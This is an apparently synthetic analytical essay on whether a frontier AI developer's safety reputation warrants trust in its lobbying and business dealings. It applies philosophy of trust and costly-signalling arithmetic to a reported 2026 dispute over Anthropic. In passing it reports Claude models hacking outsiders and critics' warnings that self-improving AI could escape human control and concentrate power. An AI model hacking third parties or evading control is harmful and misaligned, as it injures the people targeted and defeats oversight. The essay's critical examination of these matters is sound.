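# Does a company's safety reputation justify trusting its political and commercial conduct?

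## Trust, reputation and commitments: what the question asks

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, which write, program and reason across many subjects and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are prominent examples. These companies have different reputations for taking care to keep their models from causing serious harm, and Anthropic's is the strongest of the five. People disagree about whether such a reputation is a reason to trust the same company when it lobbies a legislature, sets a price or signs a contract with an army.

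The political and commercial conduct of AI companies matters because legislators, businesses and governments rely on them. Legislators who want to regulate AI get much of their knowledge of it from the firms that build it. Other businesses build products on the companies' models, so a change in price or terms can put them out of business. Governments are also customers. A developer could avoid every accident and still do a good deal of harm through any of these relationships. As its models become more capable, its choices about who may use them, and for what, begin to look more like political power.

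A *safety reputation* is the shared belief that a company takes more care than its rivals to prevent serious harm from its products. Volvo has long had one among carmakers. Because a reputation is what other people believe, it can be better or worse than the facts justify. A *safety commitment* is a public promise to test, restrict, delay or stop the development or release of an AI system under stated conditions. For example, a developer might promise to hold back a model until specialists have checked whether it would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Developers collect such promises in a document called a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

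*Political conduct* covers lobbying, drafting and opposing laws, spending on elections, and dealings with governments. For example, a company's lobbyist might ask a senator to remove a reporting requirement from a bill. *Commercial conduct* is how a company treats customers, rivals, employees, suppliers and investors, as when it raises prices for customers who cannot easily switch to another model. These categories overlap somewhat with safety, as when a developer lobbies for a law on model testing. The developer's own testing record is clearly relevant to whether legislators should believe what it tells them about that law, but much less obviously relevant to its testimony about copyright or tax.

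### Relying and trusting

In everyday speech people trust their friends, their banks and their alarm clocks. Philosophers have mostly wanted a narrower word, and much of their discussion goes back to Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), who asked what is left when trust has gone. Suppose someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. Customers may have nowhere else to buy, so they go on relying on the shop: they count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. What they have lost is confidence in other people's good will, and for Baier reliance on good will is what makes trust different from reliance of other kinds. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, relied on him without trusting him. Had he slept in one morning they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let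 them down. People who trust can be let down, or in worse cases betrayed. (*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a later paper, *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, complains with some justice that most philosophers since have dropped the milder half of that phrase.)

On this view, to trust someone is to give them the opportunity to do harm and expect them not to take it. Baier allows that a shopper may rely on the shopkeeper's love of profit and also trust him to want his customers unharmed, at least as long as that wish does not conflict with his profits. That qualification matters a great deal when the trusted party is a company.

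The political scientist Russell Hardin explained trust without relying on good will. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes his definition of trust as "encapsulated interest" from his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness*: one person trusts another because she thinks it is in his interest to take her interests seriously. He values the relationship and wants it to continue, so her interests become part of his own. This fits much of commerce, where a baker looks after his regulars because he wants them to come back. But not every hold over another person counts as trust. Henry Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, repeats Hardin's example of a man holding a gun to someone's head. The gunman doesn't need to trust his victim, because he is certain that the victim has an overwhelming interest in obeying.

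Katherine Hawley, a philosopher at St Andrews, instead explained trust in terms of commitments. In *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019), she argued that to trust someone to do something is to believe they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to honour that commitment. Matthew Bennett's *Trusting groups* (2023) illustrates the idea with a colleague who always packs too much lunch. Someone who plans to eat the leftovers is relying on the colleague, but trust is involved only if the colleague promises to bring lunch for two.

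Bennett also identifies a gap in the definition. A friend promises to come to the pub, forgets, and turns up anyway because she made the same promise to somebody else in the group. She has done what she said she would do, but this is no evidence that she keeps her promises to the first friend. So the commitment has to be the reason she acts. An AI developer that promised to delay a model for safety testing, and then delayed it because it was short of computer chips, would be in the same position.

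Hawley's definition of trust, with Bennett's repair, is serviceable. On this definition, trusting someone means relying on them to do a particular thing because one believes they are committed to doing it and able to do it. Reliance alone means counting on them for any reason, including self-interest. The other accounts are still useful because they direct an inquirer to different evidence. On Baier's account, an inquirer would look for signs that a company cares about the people it could hurt. On Hardin's, the inquirer would look at whether the company needs those people to keep dealing with it. A developer may need its business customers very much and the voters of a small country hardly at all. On Hawley's, the relevant evidence is what the company has committed to do and how it has behaved when that commitment became inconvenient.

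### Trusted by whom, to do what

More trust is not always better. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013), in *How to trust intelligently*, calls increasing trust "a stupid aim". In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* she gives the example of people who were ruined because they trusted Bernard Madoff, the fraudulent fund manager, with their savings. O'Neill thinks people should instead aim to place and refuse trust intelligently, by judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in a particular respect. Someone is trustworthy if they have those qualities in the matter at hand, whether or not anyone has noticed. *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a Gresham College lecture on audit, points out that trust benefits those who place it only if they place it well, while misplaced trust can greatly benefit people who set out to dupe them. A survey showing that the public trusts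 an AI company is therefore very weak evidence that it should.

Disappointing someone does not always make a person less trustworthy. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), Hawley describes relying on the noise of children next door to remind her to take a lunch break, because their headteacher sends them into the yard at midday. If the headteacher keeps them inside, she has not betrayed anyone's trust. Similarly, a developer that never committed to keeping its prices steady does not become untrustworthy by raising them, even if the increase badly hurts customers who had planned on the old price. An assessment of a company's commercial record therefore has to distinguish broken commitments from hard bargaining.

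The phrase "in a particular respect" matters because trust depends on what someone is trusted to do. O'Neill suggests that the sensible reply, when asked whether one trusts teachers, is "to do what?" Baier had described trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. Hawley's definition, fitted to actions, is "A trusts B to do X". On either account, "Trust the company" is incomplete and cannot yet be right or wrong, because it leaves out what the company is trusted with or trusted to do, and often who is trusting it. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes and a rival firm that buys computing power from the same supplier stand to lose quite different things.

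Baier adds that a person can fail the trust of others by taking on too much. Her example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting. The babysitter may mean well and be excellent with children, but she has still acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter, because the parents only entrusted her with the care of their child. Trust usually includes some discretion, since no parent can foresee everything that might happen in an evening, but that discretion is limited to the task. Similarly, even if everyone admires how a company tests dangerous models, that doesn't give it standing to decide what the law on such models should be.

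It is also hard to decide how broadly to define X. Hawley observes that judgements of reliability can change a great deal with the range of cases one counts. She relies on her dog to behave sensibly in public, for example, but not to stay off the furniture. "This developer keeps its word" might mean that it has run the tests it promised to run, that it has kept its safety commitments in general, or that it has kept all its promises. Evidence for the narrowest reading is the easiest to find, and both admirers and critics can move from that reading to the widest one without noticing.

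### Whether a company can be trusted at all

All these accounts began with individual people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would agree that talk of trusting groups or institutions makes sense only if it shares important features with trust between people. Hawley doubts that it needs to, and tentatively concludes that with groups, reliability is all we need. She compares a group's statement to the reading on a complicated machine. Nobody thinks the machine has given its word, but the people who designed, operate and maintain it can be blamed if the reading is false. We can resent those people even without knowing who they are, just as a householder can resent whoever wrote graffiti on the front door. Hawley also considers organisations, perhaps a public relations agency or a lobbying group, in which each employee does the job well exactly to the extent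 that the public ends up misinformed. In that case, the blame falls on the people who created the organisation or keep it going.

Bennett answers that a company can properly be trusted if it can make commitments, act on them, and respond to others' reasons. Many companies can do this, since they sign contracts, work out what a regulation demands, and sometimes change course when someone shows them a mistake. He imagines a town that hears rumours of a polluting factory. The townspeople could test the waste water themselves, study the evidence that the owner files with the regulator, or take the owner's public statements at face value. Only relying on the owner's statements requires trust in the company, and it leaves them open to deceit in a way that testing the water does not. He adds that people can rely on a company without trusting it, as a critic of the drug industry might count on the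 profit motive to produce a vaccine quickly.

Bennett's best argument is that trust in an organisation can't be just the sum of trust in its members. People can stay confident in an institution when its staff change, or when they can't name anyone who works there. They can also think well of everyone inside and still expect the institution to fail because it is dysfunctional. This seems right, but being capable of a commitment doesn't mean having one, and Bennett himself notes that large corporations claim values to launder their image. He also concedes much to Hawley on blame, since anger at BP after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill may be closer to anger at a broken machine than to indignation at a person. Matthew Clark's *The Foundations of Corporate Trustworthiness* (2024) takes a position between the two, holding that our dealings with business are mostly a matter of reliance but that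 organisations can have the capacities that trustworthiness requires.

For AI developers, the practical difference is smaller than the philosophical one. If Hawley is right, we should examine the company's internal procedures and the handful of people who run it, whereas if Bennett is right, we should ask whether the company holds a commitment that would survive those people's departure. Both questions require looking at what the company did when keeping its word went against its interests, and who has the authority to change its position. Hawley thinks the public can do without the language of trustworthiness partly because it can require institutions to be reliable. She is confident of this only for public institutions, which leaves a gap in her position here because the frontier developers named above are private companies or parts of them.

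### The airline that asks to be believed

A hypothetical airline has flown for forty years without killing a passenger. Its chief executive now wants passengers to believe that a rise in fares only covers the cost of fuel, and parliament to believe that a bill on compensation for delays would force the airline to close its rural routes. In its advertising, the airline argues that people who have trusted it with their lives should trust it on this too.

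The advertisement relies on readers not asking what they are trusting the airline to do. The airline and its passengers have almost the same interest in safety, since a crash would ruin the company and its pilots are on board. Inspectors and insurers also press it to fly safely. On fares, the airline gains what passengers lose, and nobody comparable to an inspector oversees the decision. Different people, with different skills, maintain the engines and write the submission to parliament.

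Still, it would be odd to ignore the forty years. Suppose the airline once grounded a fifth of its fleet over a hairline crack that the regulator thought harmless, and lost a year's profit as a result. Passengers learned something then about how its managers choose when caution is expensive, and the same managers set the fares. It seems reasonable to think somewhat better of them. People disagree about how much better, and in what respects.

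If we replace the airline with the developer, the question is whether company B's strong safety reputation gives A (a customer, a legislator, a rival, a citizen) a reason to trust B to do X, where X is some political or commercial act, and whether that reason is ever strong enough to support giving B more power. The advertisement and many arguments about AI companies conflate three claims that need separate support.

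One claim is that the company *deserves its reputation*. When the harm is rare, a clean record is weaker evidence of this than it looks. If an airline has made *n* flights without a fatal crash, the chance of such a run at a true crash rate of *p* per flight is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A small airline with twenty flights a day makes roughly 290,000 in forty years. A spotless record over that period is, by itself, just about compatible with a rate of one fatal crash in every 100,000 flights, which would be appalling by modern standards. Judging whether the airline is careful therefore requires looking at its maintenance and training too. When an AI developer's reputation concerns catastrophes that have never happened, its clean record is even weaker evidence.

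Another is that the reputation *predicts other conduct*, so someone who knows how careful the airline is about engines should expect it to be more honest about fares than an ordinary competitor. This inference from good conduct in one area to good conduct in another is a transfer of trust. In symbols, P(honest about fares | careful about safety) > P(honest about fares). The difference can be small. If care about safety raised the probability of honesty from 50 to 55 per cent, the claim would be true, but parliament would still be foolish not to ask for the accounts of the rural routes.

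The claim that the reputation *justifies giving the company more power* needs more support than either of these. If the airline asks to certify its own aircraft, or to chair the committee that divides landing slots among all the airlines, its probable honesty is only part of the matter, because granting the request changes what happens if that estimate is wrong. A passenger who doubts the airline's explanation of its fares can often fly with another airline, but a competitor that loses its slots has to appeal to a committee chaired by its rival. The power would also pass to the next chief executive, who may never have grounded a plane. So a person can believe that the airline has earned its reputation, expect it to deal honestly, and still vote against giving it the chair.

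## The case that costly safety choices earn wider trust

Passengers who saw their airline ground a fifth of its fleet over a hairline crack had some reason to trust its managers more, even about fares. Anthropic's defenders make the same argument about Anthropic. They add that it has made costly safety choices many times, so outsiders should trust it much more.

Their case has five steps:

1. Anthropic has repeatedly given up money, time or political favour for the sake of safety (see "Whether safety commitments have held under pressure").
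2. A company that wanted only profit or power would not have done so.
3. So its leaders hold the values they profess.
4. People with those values will also act well when they lobby, sell and compete (see "Whether good conduct in one area predicts conduct in another" and the two sections on the political and commercial record).
5. So the public may trust the company in those matters too (see "The objection that such trust puts decisive power in a few hands" and "The view that developers should be trusted only where they can be checked").

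The founders' history supports the argument. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. They had a safety team before they had a product. The seven still work together, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is responsible for the company's releases and writes its main policy essays. The people who handle safety and politics at Anthropic are therefore much closer to being the same people than those who maintained the airline's engines and wrote to parliament, which makes it more reasonable to draw conclusions about Anthropic's political conduct from its safety record.

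People rarely state all five steps together. More often, a critic asks about a lobbying decision, a defender cites a safety decision in response, and nobody mentions the steps connecting the two.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's

The fullest exchange of this kind took place in October 2026, when Anthropic faced an outcry over a leaked draft of a federal AI bill. On 19 October, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that the company's response still failed to address the central issue. Amodei replied on X two days later. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer.

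Calvin also had a list of nine, which Mowshowitz (2026) sets out in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Four of his items are about size and speed: Anthropic has its own chip design team, has signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, spends heavily on accelerating AI research, and says that its model Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of its AI development tasks. If anything, Calvin's figure for computing deals was too low. A few days later Anthropic filed the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) found that the prospectus listed about $800 billion of chip contracts and a computing bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of the year, less than a third of which went on serving customers.

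Calvin's next two items are about promises. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy to drop its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and it added a weaker compliance framework that places no binding limits on how it uses models internally. The last three items are political. Anthropic sent Congress a letter blaming a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, and later walked the letter back. After the White House reached a voluntary accord with AI companies, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". It also shared the draft bill, which would have displaced a good deal of state law.

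Amodei thanked Calvin and agreed that some of these were mistakes. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei treated the chips, the computing and the research spending as ordinary business that predated his September call for the industry to slow down. He defended the changed promises as necessary for flexibility. He accepted that the company could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better, and took responsibility, though Mowshowitz thinks he also believes that a company that never made such errors would be too cautious.

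Amodei's own list consists of:

- Anthropic's part in California's safety law SB 53;
- its strict biological safeguards;
- the delayed release of its Mythos models;
- his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*;
- its dispute with the Pentagon;
- its support for export controls on chips;
- its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies;
- its long published reports on its models;
- a contribution of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

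He wrote that these "far outweigh" Calvin's items.

Several of these are political acts, so Amodei's answer was at least partly relevant. But the mistakes he conceded when pressed were all political, which matters if safety decisions are supposed to predict how a company behaves towards legislators. He also did not ask for unexamined trust. He told Calvin that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost daily, and he called strong antibodies against corporate power healthy in a free society.

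### The race to the top

Amodei answers the charge of ambition by saying that ambition is part of the plan, which he calls the "race to the top". He argues that a company that shows how to build AI responsibly raises the bar for the whole industry, and says he has learned repeatedly that this works far better when the company is at the frontier. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to prove that careful development can also be profitable, and to get AI developers to compete on safety. The reasoning is that a laboratory two years behind could adopt every precaution and change nothing, because its rivals would say that caution was why it was behind, but they could not say this of a market leader that took the same precautions.

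If this theory is right, a company would buy $500 billion of computing power whether or not it was sincere, so the first four items on Calvin's list are very weak evidence of whether Anthropic is sincere.

The theory predicts that rivals will copy the leader's precautions, and outsiders can check whether they do. Amodei himself gives a counterexample when he says that competitors sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it. In that part of the market, companies are competing on having fewer safeguards. This doesn't refute the theory, since rivals may have copied other precautions, but it does show that being at the frontier isn't always enough to make rivals follow.

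A more modest argument, which does not depend on a company's motives, is that somebody is going to build this technology, so the public should want the most careful builder to do it. *Two Anthropics*, an essay on a personal blog, argues that unless a laboratory that cares about safety competes at the frontier, laboratories that care less will set the frontier. Amodei defended the premise that AI development will continue in an essay of 30 November 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he argued that stopping or pausing development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not get there first, and added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

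Some outsiders have come to accept this position. *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically*, another personal web page, expresses regret for earlier attacks on the company and advises engineers who insist on making AI more capable to do it at Anthropic, with DeepMind as second choice. One reason it gives is that both companies "do expensive signalling" about safety.

The best-known defence came from the investor Reid Hoffman in October 2025, after David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fearmongering. Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said that his firm, Greylock, had invested in it (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). But in the same sentence he named Microsoft, Google and OpenAI as companies trying to deploy AI the right way, and he contrasted them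 with unnamed laboratories whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist". His praise covers most of the industry and gives no reason to trust Anthropic more than OpenAI.

The comparative argument only ranks companies against each other. Mowshowitz, who admires much of what Anthropic does, thinks a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. Others dispute the ranking. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan in 2026 that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

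Even if the ranking is right, it is more useful to people who have to choose among the existing developers, such as an engineer choosing an employer or a hospital choosing a model. It helps a senator listening to a company's testimony less, because the senator doesn't have to pick a developer and can reasonably disbelieve all five.

### What a costly act reveals

The claim that a company interested only in profit or power would not have made these sacrifices is an argument about costly signals. The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic in 1973, using the example of education. Employers can't directly see how able an applicant is. Suppose a degree adds £100,000 to lifetime pay, and getting one costs an able student £60,000 in fees and effort but a weak student £140,000. Only able students will enrol, so employers can infer ability from the degree even if the course teaches nothing.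 The signal works because the degree costs weak students more. If they could also get one for £60,000, everyone would enrol and employers would learn nothing about ability from the degree, despite its expense.

A principled company and an unprincipled one probably lose about the same amount of revenue when they delay a product. The difference is in what they get in return. Let *c* be the commercial cost of a safety measure, *b* the commercial benefit that comes back later through a better reputation, and *v* the value that principled leaders place on the safety itself. An unprincipled company takes the measure only if *b* > *c*, while a principled one takes it if *b* + *v* > *c*. So the measure distinguishes the two only when

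*b* < *c* < *b* + *v*.

A sacrifice that eventually pays for itself tells an observer nothing about motive, even if it was painful at the time.

In practice nobody knows these quantities exactly, so it is better to work with probabilities. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, says that

odds after the act = odds before × P(act | principled) / P(act | unprincipled).

Suppose the odds that a company is principled are 1:3, a probability of 25 per cent. It then does something expensive that a principled company would do with probability 0.6 and an unprincipled one with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 1:1 and the probability that the company is principled rises to 50 per cent. Now suppose that the same act, at the same cost, also builds the company's brand, so an unprincipled company would do it with probability 0.5. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.2, the odds become 0.4:1,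 and the probability rises only to about 29 per cent.

This creates a problem for the race to the top. If Anthropic gets companies to compete on safety, careful behaviour becomes more profitable and *b* goes up. That is good for the world, but the better the strategy works, the less people can learn about a company from its careful behaviour.

Amodei can reply that he has nine acts to point to, not just one. He grants that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each, but says he is proud of the record as a whole. The arithmetic partly supports him. If each act has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, all nine multiply the odds by 1.2⁹, or about 5.2, and raise belief from 25 to 63 per cent.

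But multiplying like this is valid only if the acts are independent once we know what kind of company we are dealing with, and they probably aren't. An unprincipled company that made carefulness its brand would do most of the nine. Suppose half of unprincipled companies would choose that strategy and then behave exactly as a principled company does. Careful acts could then at most double the odds that a company is principled, however many there were, and belief couldn't rise above 40 per cent. To get past this limit, an observer needs acts that would not serve the brand strategy, such as sacrifices that nobody was likely to hear about, or ones that went on after the publicity had been won.

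Calvin's items belong in the same calculation. If an unprincipled company were twice as likely as a principled one to send Congress a letter that it later had to walk back, that one letter would halve the odds that the company is principled and cancel nearly four of the weak acts. Which list outweighs the other depends on how strong each item is as evidence, so counting the items doesn't settle it. The same ratios also have to apply to every company. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, relays Calvin's jibe that if OpenAI had done these nine things, Anthropic's employees would have taken them as proof of greed. Someone who considers a chip deal prudent when Anthropic signs it but greedy when OpenAI does is counting Anthropic's reputation twice.

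### What the sacrifices cost

Mythos is a class of Claude models that are unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Amodei says that Anthropic first had them in February 2026 and kept them from the general public until June, when it had stronger safeguards against misuse. In the meantime, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. He estimates that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", but, as 凤凰网 notes, he put no figure on the lost revenue. Such leads don't last long. By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

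The company also gained from the delay. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with the cynics who regard such announcements as marketing, and points out that Anthropic called Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release, then released a version with guardrails two months later under the name Fable. That timing means about half of Amodei's four months had passed before the announcement. Any developer would have spent some of the four months on testing, so the extra delay was shorter than that. Anthropic also had a selfish reason to wait, since a wave of break-ins using Claude would have hurt it badly. But the cynical reading explains the second half of the delay less well. Anthropic had its headlines on the day of the announcement and lost sales each week after that, so if it had only wanted publicity, it could have declared its safeguards satisfactory much sooner.

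Amodei told a similar story at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. The strength of this signal depends on what the company expected to lose, and nobody then knew how popular chatbots would be, even though the cost looks enormous in hindsight. But Anthropic also had little public reputation to gain at the time, which makes the delay a better signal than it would be today.

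Anthropic's filters block requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, but they also block a lot of legitimate research. Amodei says that biologists joke about them. When the filter stops a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead, and 凤凰网 reports that an August update cut these hand-offs by about 85 per cent in the company's own tests. The evidence that the filters hurt Anthropic is again mostly Amodei's word, though customers could confirm his remark that rivals mention the filters in their sales pitches. The filters also hurt the researchers whose work they interrupt. In return, Anthropic lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would probably destroy the company. An unprincipled developer would also want some protection against that, so the better evidence of Anthropic's principles is how much stricter its filters are than its competitors'.

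Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-owned firms loses it whatever those customers would have spent, and Amodei counts it among the decisions that were very costly commercially. The possible gain is unusually direct, because some of the excluded customers have connections to Anthropic's competitors. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that Amodei wants to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced American models to protect his own company's advantage. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and hardly neutral, but the motive is an obvious one. The policy also suits the many people in Washington who want to slow China's progress. A company without principles might well have adopted it, so it is one of the weaker signals on the list.

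On 18 October, the day before Calvin's post and about a month before its shares began trading, Anthropic said it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a fund for the public good. Nolan reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and later slipped closer to $1 trillion, which makes 5 per cent worth between $50 billion and $88 billion. That is a lot of money to spend on publicity, and all the shareholders, including the founders, bear the cost.

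However, The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that the fund will be a wholly owned subsidiary, so Anthropic has not given up control of the money as it would by donating to an independent charity. The company promised to explain the fund's governance later. It ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations, which removes one obvious way to gain influence, although an organisation with $50 billion to give away will have some anyway. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, recommended giving the shares directly to the public. The board may, but need not, add a further 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline that Anthropic had not disclosed.

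Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company. (Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports the pledge as 80 per cent of their wealth, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, which draws on the prospectus, reports it as 80 per cent of their equity.) Anthropic says that this pledge, the new fund and a scheme that matches employees' donations will together devote roughly 20 per cent of the company's shares to public purposes. The fund accounts for 5 per cent, so the pledge and the matching scheme account for about 15 per cent, or some $150 billion at the lower valuation. The founders will not bear most of the pledge's cost until they hand the shares over. But they made the promise very publicly, and breaking it would be embarrassing. People who mainly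 wanted to be as rich as possible would be unlikely to make it.

It tells us much less about whether they want power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders control will hold a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, and no right to profits. A founder who sells too many ordinary shares can lose a seat in that company, but the special share keeps its 50.1 per cent of the votes however much of their fortune the founders give to charity.

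## The objection that such trust puts decisive power in a few hands

Ben Thompson, the technology analyst who writes Stratechery, agrees with Anthropic's defenders that its leaders mean what they say about safety, but their sincerity worries him. In the June 2026 essay in which he sympathized with cynics about the company's marketing, he also argued that its leaders' faith in their own carefulness has led them to want power over almost everything.

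Thompson argues that Anthropic's leaders think they are the only people who really believe in superintelligence (AI that far outstrips human abilities), and so the only ones who worry enough about it. On this view, nobody else should build the most advanced models. Whoever builds the models decides how people may use them, so Anthropic should have the final say over the use of AI. He adds that the company predicts AI will be able to do all economic work. He concludes that people who hold these beliefs together effectively want "power over everything and everyone".

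Thompson thinks that sincerity makes Anthropic more effective. He says that OpenAI, a research laboratory that became a consumer business by accident, spent the years after ChatGPT in internal conflict and lost many talented people to Anthropic. He sees no such conflict among Anthropic's researchers, who can believe that they are steering humanity past the dangers of AI, and every policy that follows from this belief is also good for business. He compares Anthropic to Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users and has often been right. But people can choose not to buy a smartphone, and he doubts that they could opt out of superintelligence in the same way.

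The delayed models and forgone sales on Amodei's list don't answer this objection, because they are evidence of sincerity, which Thompson already grants. It is less clear that sincerity should make us more worried. A cynic who invokes safety to justify a self-serving policy knows he is doing it, and will stop when the policy no longer benefits him. A sincere executive may not notice that his policy is self-serving, and may continue it even after it starts to hurt him. But someone who fears a catastrophe may also change course if he learns that he is making it more likely, while a cynic would not care. Thompson also says that brilliant people who were convinced they knew what humanity needed have a sordid history. He gives no examples, and people who meant well and did good tend to be less memorable.

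### From "at the frontier" to "only us"

Thompson's argument begins by claiming that Anthropic's leaders believe nobody outside the company takes the danger seriously, but the evidence supports a milder belief, that no rival will act as responsibly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the company in September 2026, said that its staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". He attributed this to a theory that no rival will act as responsibly (Fortune, 2026). That is one departing employee's account of his colleagues, and rivals could take the danger seriously and still act less responsibly. Amodei's public conduct also fits the milder belief. In July, 1,134 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter on regulating the automation of AI research (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Amodei signed it alongside the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI unit and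 Thinking Machines, so he can hardly believe that nobody outside Anthropic is concerned.

The next step, from "we should be at the frontier" to "only we should be there", is the weakest. A company can be at the frontier alongside four others. Anthropic's remark about second place suggests a stronger claim, "we should be first", but the others could still come second. "Only we should be there" requires the others to stop, which conflicts with the race to the top, since a company that wants to raise standards by example needs rivals to follow it.

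Thompson argues that Anthropic nevertheless believes this, citing the company's initial decision to secretly limit how well Fable 5 could help people develop competing models. But a company can refuse to help a competitor without thinking that the competitor should close. Anthropic said it was worried about developers who lack "commensurate safeguards", which suggests that it would accept a developer with good enough safeguards.

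A company could still end up alone at the frontier without anyone there having wanted it. Suppose a law requires safeguards that one developer already has and its rivals would need two years to build. The careful developer would then be alone at the frontier for two years, even if its lobbyists sincerely asked only for good safeguards. This possibility seems to me the best reason to take Thompson's second step seriously, and it doesn't require knowing anyone's motives.

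Thompson's third step starts from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which the company insisted on limits to the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. A company that sets terms for its own product isn't claiming control over other companies' products. Thompson extends the argument to AI in general only by adding the belief that nobody else should build it, so this step is no stronger than the previous one.

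The last step depends on whether customers have alternatives. Thompson himself considers it a legitimate possibility that cheap open models, mostly Chinese, will keep catching up with the leading ones, in which case no developer would have much power over the economy. Governments are also still stronger than the companies. Just before he wrote, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer because the US government had ordered it to cut off foreign nationals.

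Both facts could change. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has warned of a world in which businesses cede value to "a few models that eat everything they see". Microsoft could lose out in that world, so he isn't neutral. But Thompson argues that Anthropic and OpenAI both have a strong commercial reason to create it, since customers find it hard to leave a company whose product has replaced all their other software. That reason applies whatever anyone believes about safety. The last step is therefore more convincing as a claim about two or three leading developers than about Anthropic alone. A safety reputation matters here because it might persuade the public to let one of them reach that position.

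### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of its critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds its own successors) while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They say the company uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, even though it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

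The signatories explain in a preamble why they single out Anthropic. Its rivals are in the same race, but they think only Anthropic portrays itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation to advance its commercial and political ambitions.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit run by Dan Hendrycks, was behind the campaign. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), said that the centre had "joined" a coalition, but later that month its newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, said that it had led the statement. The National reported at least 80 signatories at the launch, and the newsletter reported more than 1,000.

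The signatories come from different fields and disagree about how fast AI should develop. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the leaders of PauseAI want AI development to slow down or stop, while Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement to speed it up. Other signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the novelist Joanne Harris, several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI.

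Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, suggests that the statement could attract all its signatories because it is so vague. Verdon fears that Anthropic will use regulation to lock its competitors into its own safety requirements. Soares told Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) that superintelligence would leave no survivors whichever company built it, so for him Anthropic's character hardly matters. If Soares is right about the technology, Verdon is badly wrong. Their agreement shows that distrust of Anthropic extends beyond one camp. But people who reach the same conclusion from contradictory premises can't all have good reasons for it, so the number of signatures is little evidence of whether the charges are true.

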